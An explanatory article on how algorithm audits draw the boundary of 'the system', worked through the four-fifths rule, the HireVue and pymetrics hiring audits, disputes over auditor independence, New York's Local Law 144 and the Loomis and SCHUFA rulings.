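# What Counts as "the System" in an Algorithm Audit: Tools, Human Overseers, Institutions and the Legitimacy of Decisions

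## What an algorithm audit examines and what "the system" can mean

An algorithm audit evaluates an algorithmic system against stated questions or standards in order to hold someone to account. Audited systems include software that ranks job applicants, scores that estimate whether a defendant will face new charges, and programs that recognise faces. Academics, journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies carry out these audits. Some test the software alone. Others also study the staff who act on its output, or the agency that runs both, and a few ask whether anyone should be making the decision this way. The audit boundary separates what an auditor treats as part of the system from what the auditor treats as its surroundings. Many disputes over the quality of an audit are about where the auditor drew this boundary.

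Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with the aim of accountability. The assessors must be independent of the team that built the system, though they may work for the same company. The target must be real and specific, so a test on a toy model that the researchers trained themselves does not qualify. An abstract study of fairness that does not aim to judge anyone is not an audit either. But the definition does not specify what kind of thing the target must be.

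*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) is a literature review, so it needed a definition of an algorithm audit to decide which papers to include. Raji and Buolamwini had defined an audit as an analysis of outcomes from "a fixed algorithm or defined model within a system". Bandy used a broader definition that covered any sociotechnical system influenced by at least one algorithm, including systems that rely on human judgement. (A sociotechnical system is the software together with the people, rules and organisations that make it work and act on its output.) Bandy then excluded nine studies of how people experience or perceive a system and five about how a system came to be built, because they did not audit the algorithm itself. That rule is sensible for a review of machine behaviour, but it means that a reviewer can define the system broadly and still end up with a literature that is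 mostly about software.

Birhane and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a larger sample of 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022. Most of the audits examined products, models or algorithms. Only 15 of the abstracts they analysed described what they call ecosystem audits, which cover the communities and working environments around the software. In one of these, researchers held workshops on child welfare algorithms with front-line workers and affected families.

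### Origins in the testing of landlords

Audits were used to detect discrimination before they were applied to algorithms. US civil rights laws of the 1960s and 1970s prohibited racial discrimination in housing and employment, but compliance varied, and nobody could observe a landlord's motives directly. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) describes how auditors instead sent out actors who differed in race but were given similar incomes and backgrounds, and who followed scripts to ask about the same kinds of units. On average, landlords rejected the Black actors more often and quoted them higher rents. Because the actors matched in other respects, race was the most likely explanation.

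Auditors submit cases that differ only in race or gender and compare the results, or they compare error rates between groups. They can do this without access to the decision-maker's reasoning, which is why the approach appealed to people studying proprietary software.

A housing tester measured the treatment a person finally received, so the test captured the combined effect of the agent's prejudice, the owner's instructions and the firm's rules. An auditor who directly queries a scoring program measures an earlier step, before any recruiter or caseworker acts on the score. Unless the auditor also follows cases through to their outcomes, the audit covers less of the decision than a housing test did.

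### Internal, commissioned and uninvited auditors

Audits also differ in the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. Internal auditors are employees who did not build the system. Commissioned auditors are outsiders hired by the organisation. Uninvited external auditors, often journalists, academics or advocacy groups, have no contract with it.

Birhane and colleagues classify auditors only by whether they have a contract with the audited organization, so they count a hired outside firm as "internal". They even include the "independent auditors" of the European Union's Digital Services Act in that category. Their choice makes sense because a contract changes an auditor's incentives, even if the auditor works outside the organization. The three-way division is still useful because a reader can easily mistake a commissioned report for an uninvited one.

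A contract can give an auditor access to source code and internal data, but it also gives the client a say in what the auditor examines. Birhane and colleagues observe that contracted auditors typically seek to minimise corporate liability and test for compliance. Uninvited auditors choose their own targets but struggle to get information, and they risk retaliation and attacks on their methods once they publish. Access can be a severe problem, as with ShotSpotter, which sells police departments a network of microphones that detects gunshots. Geiger and colleagues point out that an outsider who wanted to test the network directly would have to fire a gun in the street, or play a recording of one, and wait to see whether officers came. The company offered the American Civil Liberties Union a confidential review of its source code, but not its data. The organisation declined, partly because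 it lacked resources and partly because the code alone would not be enough to assess the system.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Audits of hiring tools often rely on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of a reference group, usually the group with the highest rate. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately disadvantages one group. The rule comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted jointly with three other federal agencies.

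Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs at a company. A screening tool passes 500 of the men and 450 of the women, so its impact ratio is 0.45 divided by 0.50, or 0.90. Recruiters then interview everyone who passed and hire 100 men and 60 women. Over the whole process, 10% of the men and 6% of the women are hired, a ratio of 0.60. The tool's ratio is above the threshold, but the ratio for the whole process is well below it. The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage, here 0.90 for the tool and about 0.67 for the recruiters. An auditor can therefore infer little about the outcome from a good ratio at one stage without measuring the other stages.

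The threshold is not a strict cutoff. Under EEOC (1978), smaller differences can still amount to adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant. With 1,000 applicants in each group, even the tool's gap of 50 people is larger than chance would usually produce. Conversely, a low ratio may not be evidence of adverse impact if the numbers are small. If 100 men and 100 women had applied and the company had hired 10 of the men and 6 of the women, the ratio would still be 0.60, but chance could easily explain the difference of four hires.

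The "bottom line" provision of the same guidelines, written decades before hiring algorithms became a concern, puts the audit boundary around the whole selection process rather than the test. Enforcement agencies look first at the total process, and if it shows no adverse impact, they will not usually expect the employer to evaluate the components. A tool with a ratio of 0.70 could therefore escape scrutiny if recruiters later selected women at 1.2 times the rate of men, since the combined ratio would be 0.84. The provision has exceptions, and it concerns only how the agencies use their discretion.

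The federal standing of these guidelines is now in doubt. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), a technical document on assessing adverse impact in selection tools that use AI, applied the four-fifths rule of thumb to those tools, according to JD Supra. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent and so push employers towards race-based decisions. It would also require anyone bringing a claim to prove that a particular practice caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices, which shifts attention from the total process back to its parts.

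The opinion does not amend Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains. The commission has nonetheless moved to withdraw the guidelines. Its regulatory agenda projected final action on part of them in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, the National Law Review reported. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission is under White House review. Rescission would remove the commission's official reason for treating 0.80 as the threshold, though auditors could still compute the ratio.

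### The coin, the thrower and the toss

Geiger and colleagues explain the boundary problem with an example from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Deborah Nolan, who wrote in 2002 about how hard it is to make a biased coin for students to test. A die is easy to load, but when coin tosses come out biased, the cause is usually how someone throws the coin.

Suppose an office settles disputes by tossing a coin, and the losers suspect cheating. Out of 1,000 tosses, 560 have come up heads. A fair process would give about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 560 is nearly four standard deviations too high and chance is a poor explanation. But an auditor cannot determine from the record of tosses whether the coin or the thrower is at fault. To find out, the auditor has to give the coin to a different thrower and the thrower a different coin. If the original thrower still gets too many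 heads with the new coin, and the new thrower does not with the original coin, then the coin is fair. An auditor who had tested only the coin, under fair throws, would have correctly certified it and missed the cheating.

The auditor could examine more than the coin and the hand. If the office employs people to watch the tosses, it matters how many bad throws they notice and whether they have the power to order another. The auditor could also ask whether the office should be settling these disputes by coin toss at all, a question that more tosses cannot answer. Someone who loses a home on an honest toss of a fair coin, under close supervision, still has a complaint. Geiger and colleagues hold that statistics cannot settle this complaint. They use the sociologist Bruno Latour's distinction between "matters of fact" and "matters of concern" to separate it from the questions that statistics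 can settle.

In an algorithmic system, the coin corresponds to the tool, the software that scores, ranks, flags or classifies, considered apart from its users. The people who watch the tosses correspond to human overseers, who review, confirm or override the tool's output. The doubt about tossing coins at all corresponds to the question of legitimacy, which is whether an institution is entitled to make this decision about people by this method, however accurate it is.

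The coin analogy is incomplete because algorithmic systems, unlike coins, depend on people who enter, clean and label data, and they change as new data arrive. They also depend on choices by the deployer, the organisation that uses the tool to make decisions, as distinct from the vendor that built it. This labour and these choices could also count as part of the system, and an auditor who examines only the finished tool and its users will miss them.

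COMPAS, a risk score that some US courts use, has all of these elements. The tool combines a defendant's answers to up to 137 questions with a criminal record to score the likelihood of a new charge. A judge sees the score when deciding whether to release the defendant before trial, and so acts as the overseer. The score also depends on the interviewer who asks the questions, the staff who keep the records, and the police, whose arrests help determine who counts as having reoffended. Reporters at ProPublica, a news organisation, investigated the tool's use in Broward County, Florida, and found that judges interpreted scores selectively and that the imported criminal records contained errors. A test of the formula alone would have revealed neither problem. Even proving the formula accurate would not settle whether a court may hold people in jail partly because their answers about childhood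 resemble those of people who went on to reoffend.

### What an auditor examines and what an auditor asks

The "scope" of an audit can mean either what the auditor examines or which questions the auditor asks about it. Geiger and colleagues call these the scope of the system and the scope of the inquiry. An audit can be wide in one and narrow in the other.

Scrutiny of Twitter's image-cropping algorithm expanded to more kinds of bias but stayed on the algorithm itself. After a viral post showed the algorithm disproportionately cropping out Black faces, the company opened it to an audit competition. Participants found similar biases against images of people who were elderly, disabled or heavy, and against images that included Arabic script. The "bottom line" provision in the hiring guidelines, by contrast, covers everything between application and job offer, including recruiters, but tests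 only whether selection rates differ too much between groups.

Even a narrow question, such as whether outcomes differ by race, requires an auditor to decide how to define race. The auditor could use the identity people report for themselves, the judgement of someone labelling photographs, or skin tone, which is easier to standardise but does not always match identity. Each choice can put different people in the groups, and so can change the result even if what is being audited stays the same.

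Legitimacy is a question one can raise about anything an auditor can observe, whether the tool, the overseers or the labour behind them. Adding more components to the audit will not answer it. An auditor might spend a year inside a welfare office, interview everyone who handles a case, and never ask whether the office should be scoring claimants.

The two kinds of narrowness also need different remedies. An auditor who has asked too few questions can sometimes fix this easily by computing another ratio from records already in hand. Widening the object of the audit usually requires access to more people, workplaces and documents, and whoever controls that access can refuse. Critics of two well-known audits of hiring software, from HireVue and Pymetrics, complained that the audits were narrow in both ways.

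## How the scope of an audit is settled: two hiring audits

Auditors rarely choose a scope by themselves. Whoever commissions an audit picks the auditor, whose training affects what they notice. The contract can fix the questions before work begins, and access to code, data and people limits which of them the auditor can answer. A test already set out in law is far easier to run than one the auditor would have to invent. Publication rights determine how much outsiders later learn about these constraints. In 2020 two vendors of hiring software, HireVue and pymetrics, each paid outsiders for an audit. The published documents show how these factors shaped the audits, more clearly for pymetrics than for HireVue.

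### One use case at HireVue

HireVue sells software for video interviews. Candidates answer questions on a webcam and play short psychometric games, and algorithms score the results. In April and May 2020, the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) audited the ready-made assessments that employers use for early-career and campus hiring. ORCAA's founder, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a sceptical book about algorithmic decisions. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the assessments score each candidate in eight areas, such as communication and adaptability, and the scores determine a ranking. The highest-ranked candidates go on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked are rejected, and a human reviewer considers the rest.

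ORCAA mainly interviewed people. It asked HireVue's data scientists, psychologists and lawyers how the algorithm could fail and what that would mean for them. It asked the same questions of a client, a fairness researcher and organisations that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA then set out the answers in a grid of stakeholders and concerns, and worked with HireVue to pick the most serious concerns and agree a list of tasks for each. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, called this approach "pretty holistic" in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). That description fits the questions, which extended to accents, disability, and candidates who give up halfway through.

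The evidence for the answers was more limited. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reported that ORCAA read HireVue's documentation and met its experts but did not look at the code or the training data. ORCAA accepted HireVue's word on which remedies were already in place. It also accepted the company's assurances about data security, because cybersecurity was outside ORCAA's expertise.

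To check the scores for bias, ORCAA relied on the four-fifths rule and on tests that HireVue already ran. HireVue compares pass rates by gender, age, race and ethnicity. An impact ratio above 0.8 counts as reassuring if the sample has at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. A separate test checks whether chance could explain the gap. If both tests point to adverse impact, HireVue does not release the assessment. If the evidence is partial, it recommends that clients not use the assessment to disqualify anyone. The audit did not examine whether clients follow that recommendation, which was a question for the clients.

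ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also found them valid, meaning that the models accurately predicted the scores that trained human reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have achieved in psychometric tests. The models for the video questions were therefore judged by how well they matched human raters. If those raters mark people down for a regional accent, a model that matches them closely will do well on this measure and mark the same people down. HireVue had compared native with non-native English speakers by then, but had not yet looked at regional accents.

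Agreement with raters also does not show whether a candidate with a high adaptability score adapts well at work. HireVue did sell custom assessments meant to predict job performance, built around a client's sales figures, staff turnover or performance reviews. ORCAA states that it did not audit these assessments.

### The videos that went to a human reviewer

One finding concerns candidates whom the algorithm did not score. HireVue's software first checked whether a video contained enough speech to produce a meaningful score. If the candidate was inaudible or the clip was very short, the software set the video aside for a human reviewer, a step that HireVue calls "thresholding". The company had introduced this step because it was concerned that scoring answers with too little speech by algorithm could disadvantage some groups.

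About 5% of videos went to a reviewer this way, and an analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed by ethnicity. A key reason was that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers for accurate scoring, then began to score them by algorithm, which closed the gap in referral rates.

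It is much less clear that the remedy helped anyone. Suppose that reviewers used to assess 80 of every 1,000 minority candidates and 40 of every 1,000 others, and that after the change they assessed 40 of every 1,000 in both groups. For every 1,000 minority candidates, the algorithm would now assess 40 whom a person would have assessed before. Those 40 are better off only if the algorithm scores a short answer at least as favorably as the reviewer would have, and ORCAA reports no comparison of the two. ORCAA does acknowledge the same uncertainty in another case. Stakeholders worried that models using visual data would send candidates with head or face coverings to human review more often, and ORCAA writes that nobody could tell whether this would help or hurt those candidates.

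To find out, an auditor would have needed the reviewers' decisions as well as the algorithm's. Human reviewers mattered even more across HireVue's wider business. The company told Fortune that only about 20% of its customers used the predictive scoring (*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021). The rest had people watch the videos.

### Checking the critics against the report

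HireVue (2021) announced the results in a press release that quoted the "work as advertised" finding but inserted the company's name before "assessments". In ORCAA's report, the sentence refers to the pre-built assessments under audit. With the name added, a reader could easily think the finding covered everything HireVue sold, although the company told The Markup that the release had specified a particular scenario.

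In *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, a Fast Company article, Engler (2021) objected that the audit had not examined the assessments HireVue had been criticized for. Engler named two features, facial analysis and predictions of employee performance. The report supports the complaint about performance predictions, since those belong to the custom assessments.

ORCAA does not list facial analysis as an exclusion. Its report records stakeholders' discomfort with it and notes that HireVue was no longer building visual features into new models and was removing them from old ones at each annual review. That phase-out began before the audit, as VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* also pointed out. But some older models still used visual features, and ORCAA describes no test of whether those features were biased, so Engler's complaint is right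 in substance.

It is harder to establish who kept the scope narrow. Engler wrote that the audit made clear that ORCAA had proposed more holistic examinations, but the eight-page report contains no such statement. Geiger and colleagues, citing Engler, write that HireVue "did not allow" the audit to cover the controversial features, but Engler had said only that a company in HireVue's position can decline to expand an audit. Zuloaga, however, told The Markup that HireVue was open to any type of audit and did not limit access, and that ORCAA asked to focus on a single use case. O'Neil said she could not comment.

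Zuloaga called the use case "representative", but ORCAA writes that it was not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business. ORCAA says it had encouraged the company to choose a "challenging" case because complex examples teach more. That is a reasonable ground for a narrow audit, and an auditor could give it without any pressure from the client. The public record shows that the audit was narrow, but not that HireVue refused a wider one.

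HireVue's publication terms made this harder to resolve. To download the report, readers had to agree not to share it, so Engler could describe the relevant passages but not quote them.

### What pymetrics and Northeastern agreed in advance

The pymetrics audit is much better documented. The company screens applicants with twelve games adapted from psychological studies. For each client, typically 50 to 100 high-performing employees play the games, and pymetrics trains a model to distinguish their play from a comparison group's. Applicants then play, and the model sorts them into three tiers. Usually those below the 50th percentile are "Not Recommended" and those at or above the 70th are "Highly Recommended". Before release, pymetrics tests the model on a separate set of past players who have stated their gender and ethnicity, and requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8 at both cut-offs.

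Computer scientists at Northeastern University audited this process in the summer of 2020. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) call the arrangement a "cooperative audit" because the company willingly gave its private source code and data to auditors who were not its employees.

The contract between Northeastern University and pymetrics set a price of $104,465 and included the scope as an exhibit. The parties agreed on two conditions for fairness before the auditors opened the code. Any model ready for deployment must have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 between gender or racial groups, and pymetrics must not deploy a model that it cannot bring up to that standard. But the contract left the methods to the lead auditor, Christo Wilson, and allowed the team to attack the system with artificial training data, such as a sample made up entirely of white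 men. The team kept its planned tests secret from pymetrics throughout.

Within those terms, Wilson and colleagues asked five questions:

1. Does the source code carry out the four-fifths test as the company's documentation describes?
2. Do the models use demographic data as an input?
3. Can corrupted or deliberately biased training data get an unfair model past the test?
4. Do safeguards exist against mistakes or malice by pymetrics' own staff?
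5. Does the way the company prepares its data rest on assumptions that could make the test misleading?

### What the auditors found at pymetrics

The code did what the documentation described for all seven EEOC gender and ethnic categories. The training data contained no demographic information and no obvious stand-ins for it, such as postcodes. The auditors tried to defeat the test by acting as a dishonest client who supplies manipulated data. Such a client might have one employee play the games 50 times and invent 50 performance records. Every attack failed, because the software either produced a compliant model despite the bad data or could not produce one, and the process stopped.

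With the fourth question, the audit covered people as well as software. Nothing in the code stopped a data scientist from training a model, skipping the bias test and uploading the result, and the production system did not repeat the test. Instead, pymetrics relied on manual review. The data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, enter figures such as pass rates and justify in writing any significant departure from the standard procedure. A second data scientist then reviewed the work and the checklist. Wilson and colleagues judged this a reasonable safeguard, since two people would have to collude to release a biased model on purpose.

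This judgement rests on the design of the review. The auditors did not slip biased models into the queue to see how many the second reviewer caught, and they list insider attacks among the things they did not attempt. The people they included all worked for the vendor. The audit excluded recruiters at the client companies, who see the three tiers and decide whom to interview.

The auditors also examined how pymetrics prepares data when a player skips a game. By default, it fills the gap with the median value for all players. This could distort the bias test if groups play differently or skip different amounts, and the auditors found both. Men and women differed significantly on 19 or 30 of the 64 features, depending on the statistical test. The auditors then filled the gaps by other methods and recalculated the impact ratios. The model still passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile,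 a range that includes the two pymetrics normally uses. However, this result covers only one model. The auditors received seven completed projects, five of them chosen at random by pymetrics from its recent work, but only one came with its data.

The team could not directly examine one remaining weakness in the bias test, which uses past players who volunteered their demographic details. If an employer's future applicants differ from those players, a model can pass before release and fail in use. Wilson and colleagues were somewhat reassured by an internal pymetrics study of four clients, and more so by the company's practice of retesting models on real applicants after deployment. But they list retesting among the things they did not audit, although the contract had provided for pymetrics to walk them through its later review of live models, so their assurance about real applicants depends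 on a procedure they took on trust.

### Why the exclusions were there

Wilson and colleagues publish a long list of what their audit left out, for various reasons. Some exclusions followed from the legal standard. The auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule, the impact ratio or the demographic categories, because US regulators had set them. They also agreed not to examine combinations of categories, such as Black women, because regulators did not treat these as protected groups.

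The last exclusion can hide a large disparity. Suppose that 100 people from each of four groups apply, and that a model passes 60 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 40 Black women. Women pass at 45% and men at 55%, a ratio of 0.82. Black applicants also pass at 45% and white applicants at 55%, so the model satisfies the rule for both sex and race. Yet Black women pass at only two-thirds the rate of white men. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics was interested in examining such combinations, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that the law did not recognise could have created grounds for a legal dispute. The rule therefore discouraged the company from going beyond it, even though it gave the auditors something definite to test.

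Other exclusions came from missing data or missing skills. The auditors had no data from a new set of numerical and logical games, so they could not comment on those. They did not ask whether the original games measure human capabilities, or whether those capabilities matter for a job, because as computer scientists they felt unable to judge. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues explain in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, their report to the company, that pymetrics selected them for their experience in auditing the algorithms of large platforms. A team that included an occupational psychologist could have asked these questions about the games.

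### Whether the games measure anything

In *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2021) treat this question as the most important. They cite the pymetrics audit as an example of a scope limited to concerns the developer sets in advance. They argue that an auditor can confirm that a tool works as intended even when the intention rests on a mistaken idea about people.

The four-fifths rule cannot detect that kind of mistake. A program that ignored the games and chose applicants by lottery would pass every group at about the same rate, and so would satisfy the rule. pymetrics did require its models to distinguish a client's best employees from other players to a minimum standard, which a lottery would fail. But an applicant who plays the games like the best employees may not be good at the job, and the audit did not test whether the two are linked.

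Sloane and colleagues propose that auditors fill in a matrix for each hiring tool. Auditors would record the tool's data and function, the assumption that makes it seem useful, and the intellectual history of that assumption. For pymetrics, Sloane and colleagues enter "Gameplay is a predictor of job success" as the assumption and trace it to eugenics, which they describe as the idea that ability is innate and that testing can reveal it.

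This is weak evidence about pymetrics. Sloane and colleagues completed the matrix from public information and historical research, but only a validation study, not the history of an idea, could determine whether a given score predicts performance. pymetrics showed Wilson's team a confidential presentation of such studies, and the team urged the company to publish them. Until it did, outsiders could not confirm either the company's claim or the critics' suspicion.

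The same paper suggests a more practical way to test the assumption. If a tool is supposed to measure a stable trait, an auditor can submit the same people's information twice, changing something irrelevant such as the file type, and see whether the scores change. This requires neither the source code nor a theory of personality. Sloane and colleagues also want auditors to consider which other hiring software is used before and after the tool. If an earlier program shows a job advertisement mostly to men, a screening test that treats men and women equally will still pass mostly men.

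### Payment, authorship and independence

A second group of critics focused on the auditors' relationship with the company. The audit was published as a paper at FAccT, the leading academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Four of its eight authors were pymetrics employees, and the chief executive was listed last, a position that computer scientists often reserve for the senior author. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argue in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that this authorship, together with the company's money and its role in defining the scope, put the independence of the research in doubt. They note that Wilson sat on the conference's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper, and that pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited".

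Young and colleagues' comparison with medicine is the most useful part of their argument. Reviews of drug trials have found that company-sponsored research can use rigorous methods and still favour the sponsor, through selective publication and how researchers interpret the results. The worry about pymetrics is that the auditors may have tested well a question that suited the company. Young and colleagues object in particular that the auditors accepted the company's definition of fairness, and they doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the findings had been unfavourable.

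The auditors anticipated much of this in their paper. They write that pymetrics staff contributed to the background, design and discussion of the manuscript, but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. Wilson's public page, *Algorithm Audits*, includes the contract, the budget and a non-compete agreement that bars him from working for pymetrics' competitors. It also includes the final report, which the Northeastern team wrote alone, except for one section removed at pymetrics' request because it described proprietary technology. The contract allowed pymetrics to read a publication 30 days in advance, ask for confidential details to be removed, and have its efforts to fix any problems recorded, but it did not allow the company to edit or suppress the findings.

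These terms answer part of the criticism, because they left the auditors free to publish negative findings about pymetrics. They do not settle doubts about the joint paper, which the two sides agreed to write only after the audit was over. It is hard to imagine the company's chief executive signing a damning one. The charge that the company defined the scope is true of the meaning of fairness and much of the list of exclusions, but not of the attacks on the code, which the auditors designed in secret.

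Wilson and colleagues say that the university received all the money, as a grant, before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics could not withhold it over a bad result. The contract is only just consistent with this account, since the last third of the fee was due within 30 days of the project's completion and the final report within 60. It is therefore generous to describe the payments as "made up-front", as the auditors' report does. Early payment also leaves a subtler incentive in place, because an auditor may hope for further work. The team considered working for nothing but decided against it because unpaid audits would shut out anyone without another income and exploit the graduate students who did part of the work.

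The critics also had connections. Young and colleagues disclose a social relationship with the founder of Parity, an auditing firm that they call a competitor of pymetrics. The Markup identifies the founder as Rumman Chowdhury, who proposed the matrix in a paper with two coauthors. These connections show how small the field was, but they don't refute either critique.

### Money, access and the lack of a standard

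In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* (2021), Engler compared the two audits and found the pymetrics audit far more thorough because its auditors had worked with code and data, not just documents. Engler suggests money helps explain the difference, since academics have other sources of income while a consultancy depends on its clients. Similarly, in its discussion of corporate social responsibility audits, *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points to precedents for auditors being compromised by the companies that select and pay them.

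Two cases cannot establish the point, and the audited company paid for each audit. The HireVue case may also have a simpler explanation, since by Zuloaga's account ORCAA asked for details of the company's bias analyses but cared more about how the algorithm affected people. That approach has merits. ORCAA consulted organisations that speak for job seekers, and the thresholding problem came to light as a result of its audit. The Northeastern team had much better access but describes no interviews with applicants.

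Auditors who spoke to The Markup described clients' control over scope and publication as a routine problem. O'Neil said she most often loses a job because company lawyers fear that an audit will find a problem they cannot fix, and that the company could then no longer plead ignorance. Chowdhury had turned down audits when companies insisted on reviewing the results before publication. By that standard she might have declined the pymetrics contract, even though its review clause gave the company no power to edit.

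*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest survey of the field from this period. The researchers identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in auditing AI, received 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leading figures, including O'Neil and the chief executive of pymetrics. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and most respondents were in the United States, so the results describe a small professional circle. Costanza-Chock and colleagues classify both hiring audits as "second-party", their term for commissioned audits, whereas pymetrics had marketed its audit as "third-party".

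Some of the criticism led the FAccT conference to change its disclosure rules. In 2021 members of the FAccT community wrote an open letter to the conference's leadership about audits that companies had funded and co-written. For 2022 the conference introduced more detailed funding disclosures, with an optional statement of the funder's role at each stage of the research. Young and colleagues welcomed this but wanted a field-wide registry of research funding. The published pymetrics paper already disclosed the company's funding, so the new rules would have made a difference there mainly if the reviewers had seen the disclosure before accepting the paper.

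Disclosing who chose an audit's questions does not change who chooses them. Costanza-Chock and colleagues would change that by requiring independent audits against clearly defined standards. New York City had by then passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring tools. A fixed standard would stop a vendor from negotiating its own definition of fairness, but it might not make audits wider. The pymetrics auditors gave a legal standard as one of their main reasons for leaving questions out.

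## When the law counts a tool that assists a human decision

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of software that helps them choose among applicants. It was the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial systems. Employers need the audit only if the software plays a large enough part in the decision. Several other laws on automated decisions have a similar condition, so an organisation can sometimes take a tool out of a law's scope by adding a human reviewer, without changing the tool.

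Suppose a company receives 200 applications for a job. Software scores them and gives the recruiter a ranked list, which company policy lets the recruiter ignore. A careful recruiter reads all 200 applications and forms a view before looking at the list. A hurried recruiter starts at the top and stops after finding ten people to interview, so nobody reads most of the applications. The software and the policy are the same in both cases, but some laws treat the two recruiters differently.

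### New York's test of how much a score weighs

The New York statute covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*. An ordinary reader would probably think a ranked list substantially assists both recruiters.

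The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, gave the phrase a narrower meaning. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law applies if the employer relies solely on the output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions. The department says it revised the definition between drafts "to ensure greater focus". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) cites an analysis of the public comments which found that industry lobbying shaped the definition.

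The result of the weight test depends on how an employer groups its criteria. Suppose the careful recruiter gives the software's score a weight of 40% and "experience and education" a weight of 60%. The score is not the heaviest criterion, so the law does not require an audit. If the company lists experience and education separately, at 30% each, the score becomes the heaviest criterion and the law requires an audit, even though the company would choose the same people.

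The hurried recruiter is easier to classify, because the ranking was the only factor for applicants whose files the recruiter never opened. The rule also covers early screening, as in its example of an employer that uses a tool to screen résumés but not to make the final choice. But the company could still describe the ranking as one consideration among many, and an outsider would have trouble proving otherwise.

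Even the organisation using a tool may not know how much its ranking influenced a decision. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, where an analyst searches a commercial platform, reviews the profiles it returns and builds a shortlist for the employer. The agency kept no record of how analysts chose their search terms, which candidates the platform had left out, or why analysts picked the people they did. An agency without these records could not confidently apply New York's test to itself.

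### A score that a judge considers and a score that a bank follows

Courts have faced the same question about scores outside hiring. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence from a judge who had seen the defendant's COMPAS risk scores. Eric Loomis had argued that he could not properly challenge a score whose formula the vendor kept secret. The court held that a judge may consider the score alongside other factors, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing the scores to carry written warnings, including one that the formula is secret. The chief justice wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

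Outsiders can't easily check whether a judge relied on a score or only considered it. In Loomis's case, the sentencing judge said that the score only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it. A judge can say this sincerely and still be mistaken, because people can defer to a machine without noticing.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Read literally, the word "solely" would exclude any decision in which a person takes part.

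In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited how far a company can avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to someone else. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase the entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

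The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. If the lender alone made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender could not explain it because it lacked the information. The CJEU agreed that the gap created a risk of circumventing Article 22. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

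In assessing how a score had influenced a human decision, the Wisconsin court accepted a judge's account of a single case, whereas the CJEU pointed to a pattern across cases. An auditor can measure that pattern by comparing scores with outcomes. A strong match does not prove that a lender defers to the score, since the lender might reach the same conclusions independently, but it is better evidence than the lender's assurance that somebody reviewed each application.

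The hurried recruiter plausibly draws strongly on the ranking, so under the SCHUFA ruling the vendor that produced it may itself have made a decision under Article 22. The careful recruiter probably does not draw strongly on it. The ruling is less clearly relevant if the company built its own ranking software, because the company would then hold the information an applicant needs, leaving no gap in legal protection.

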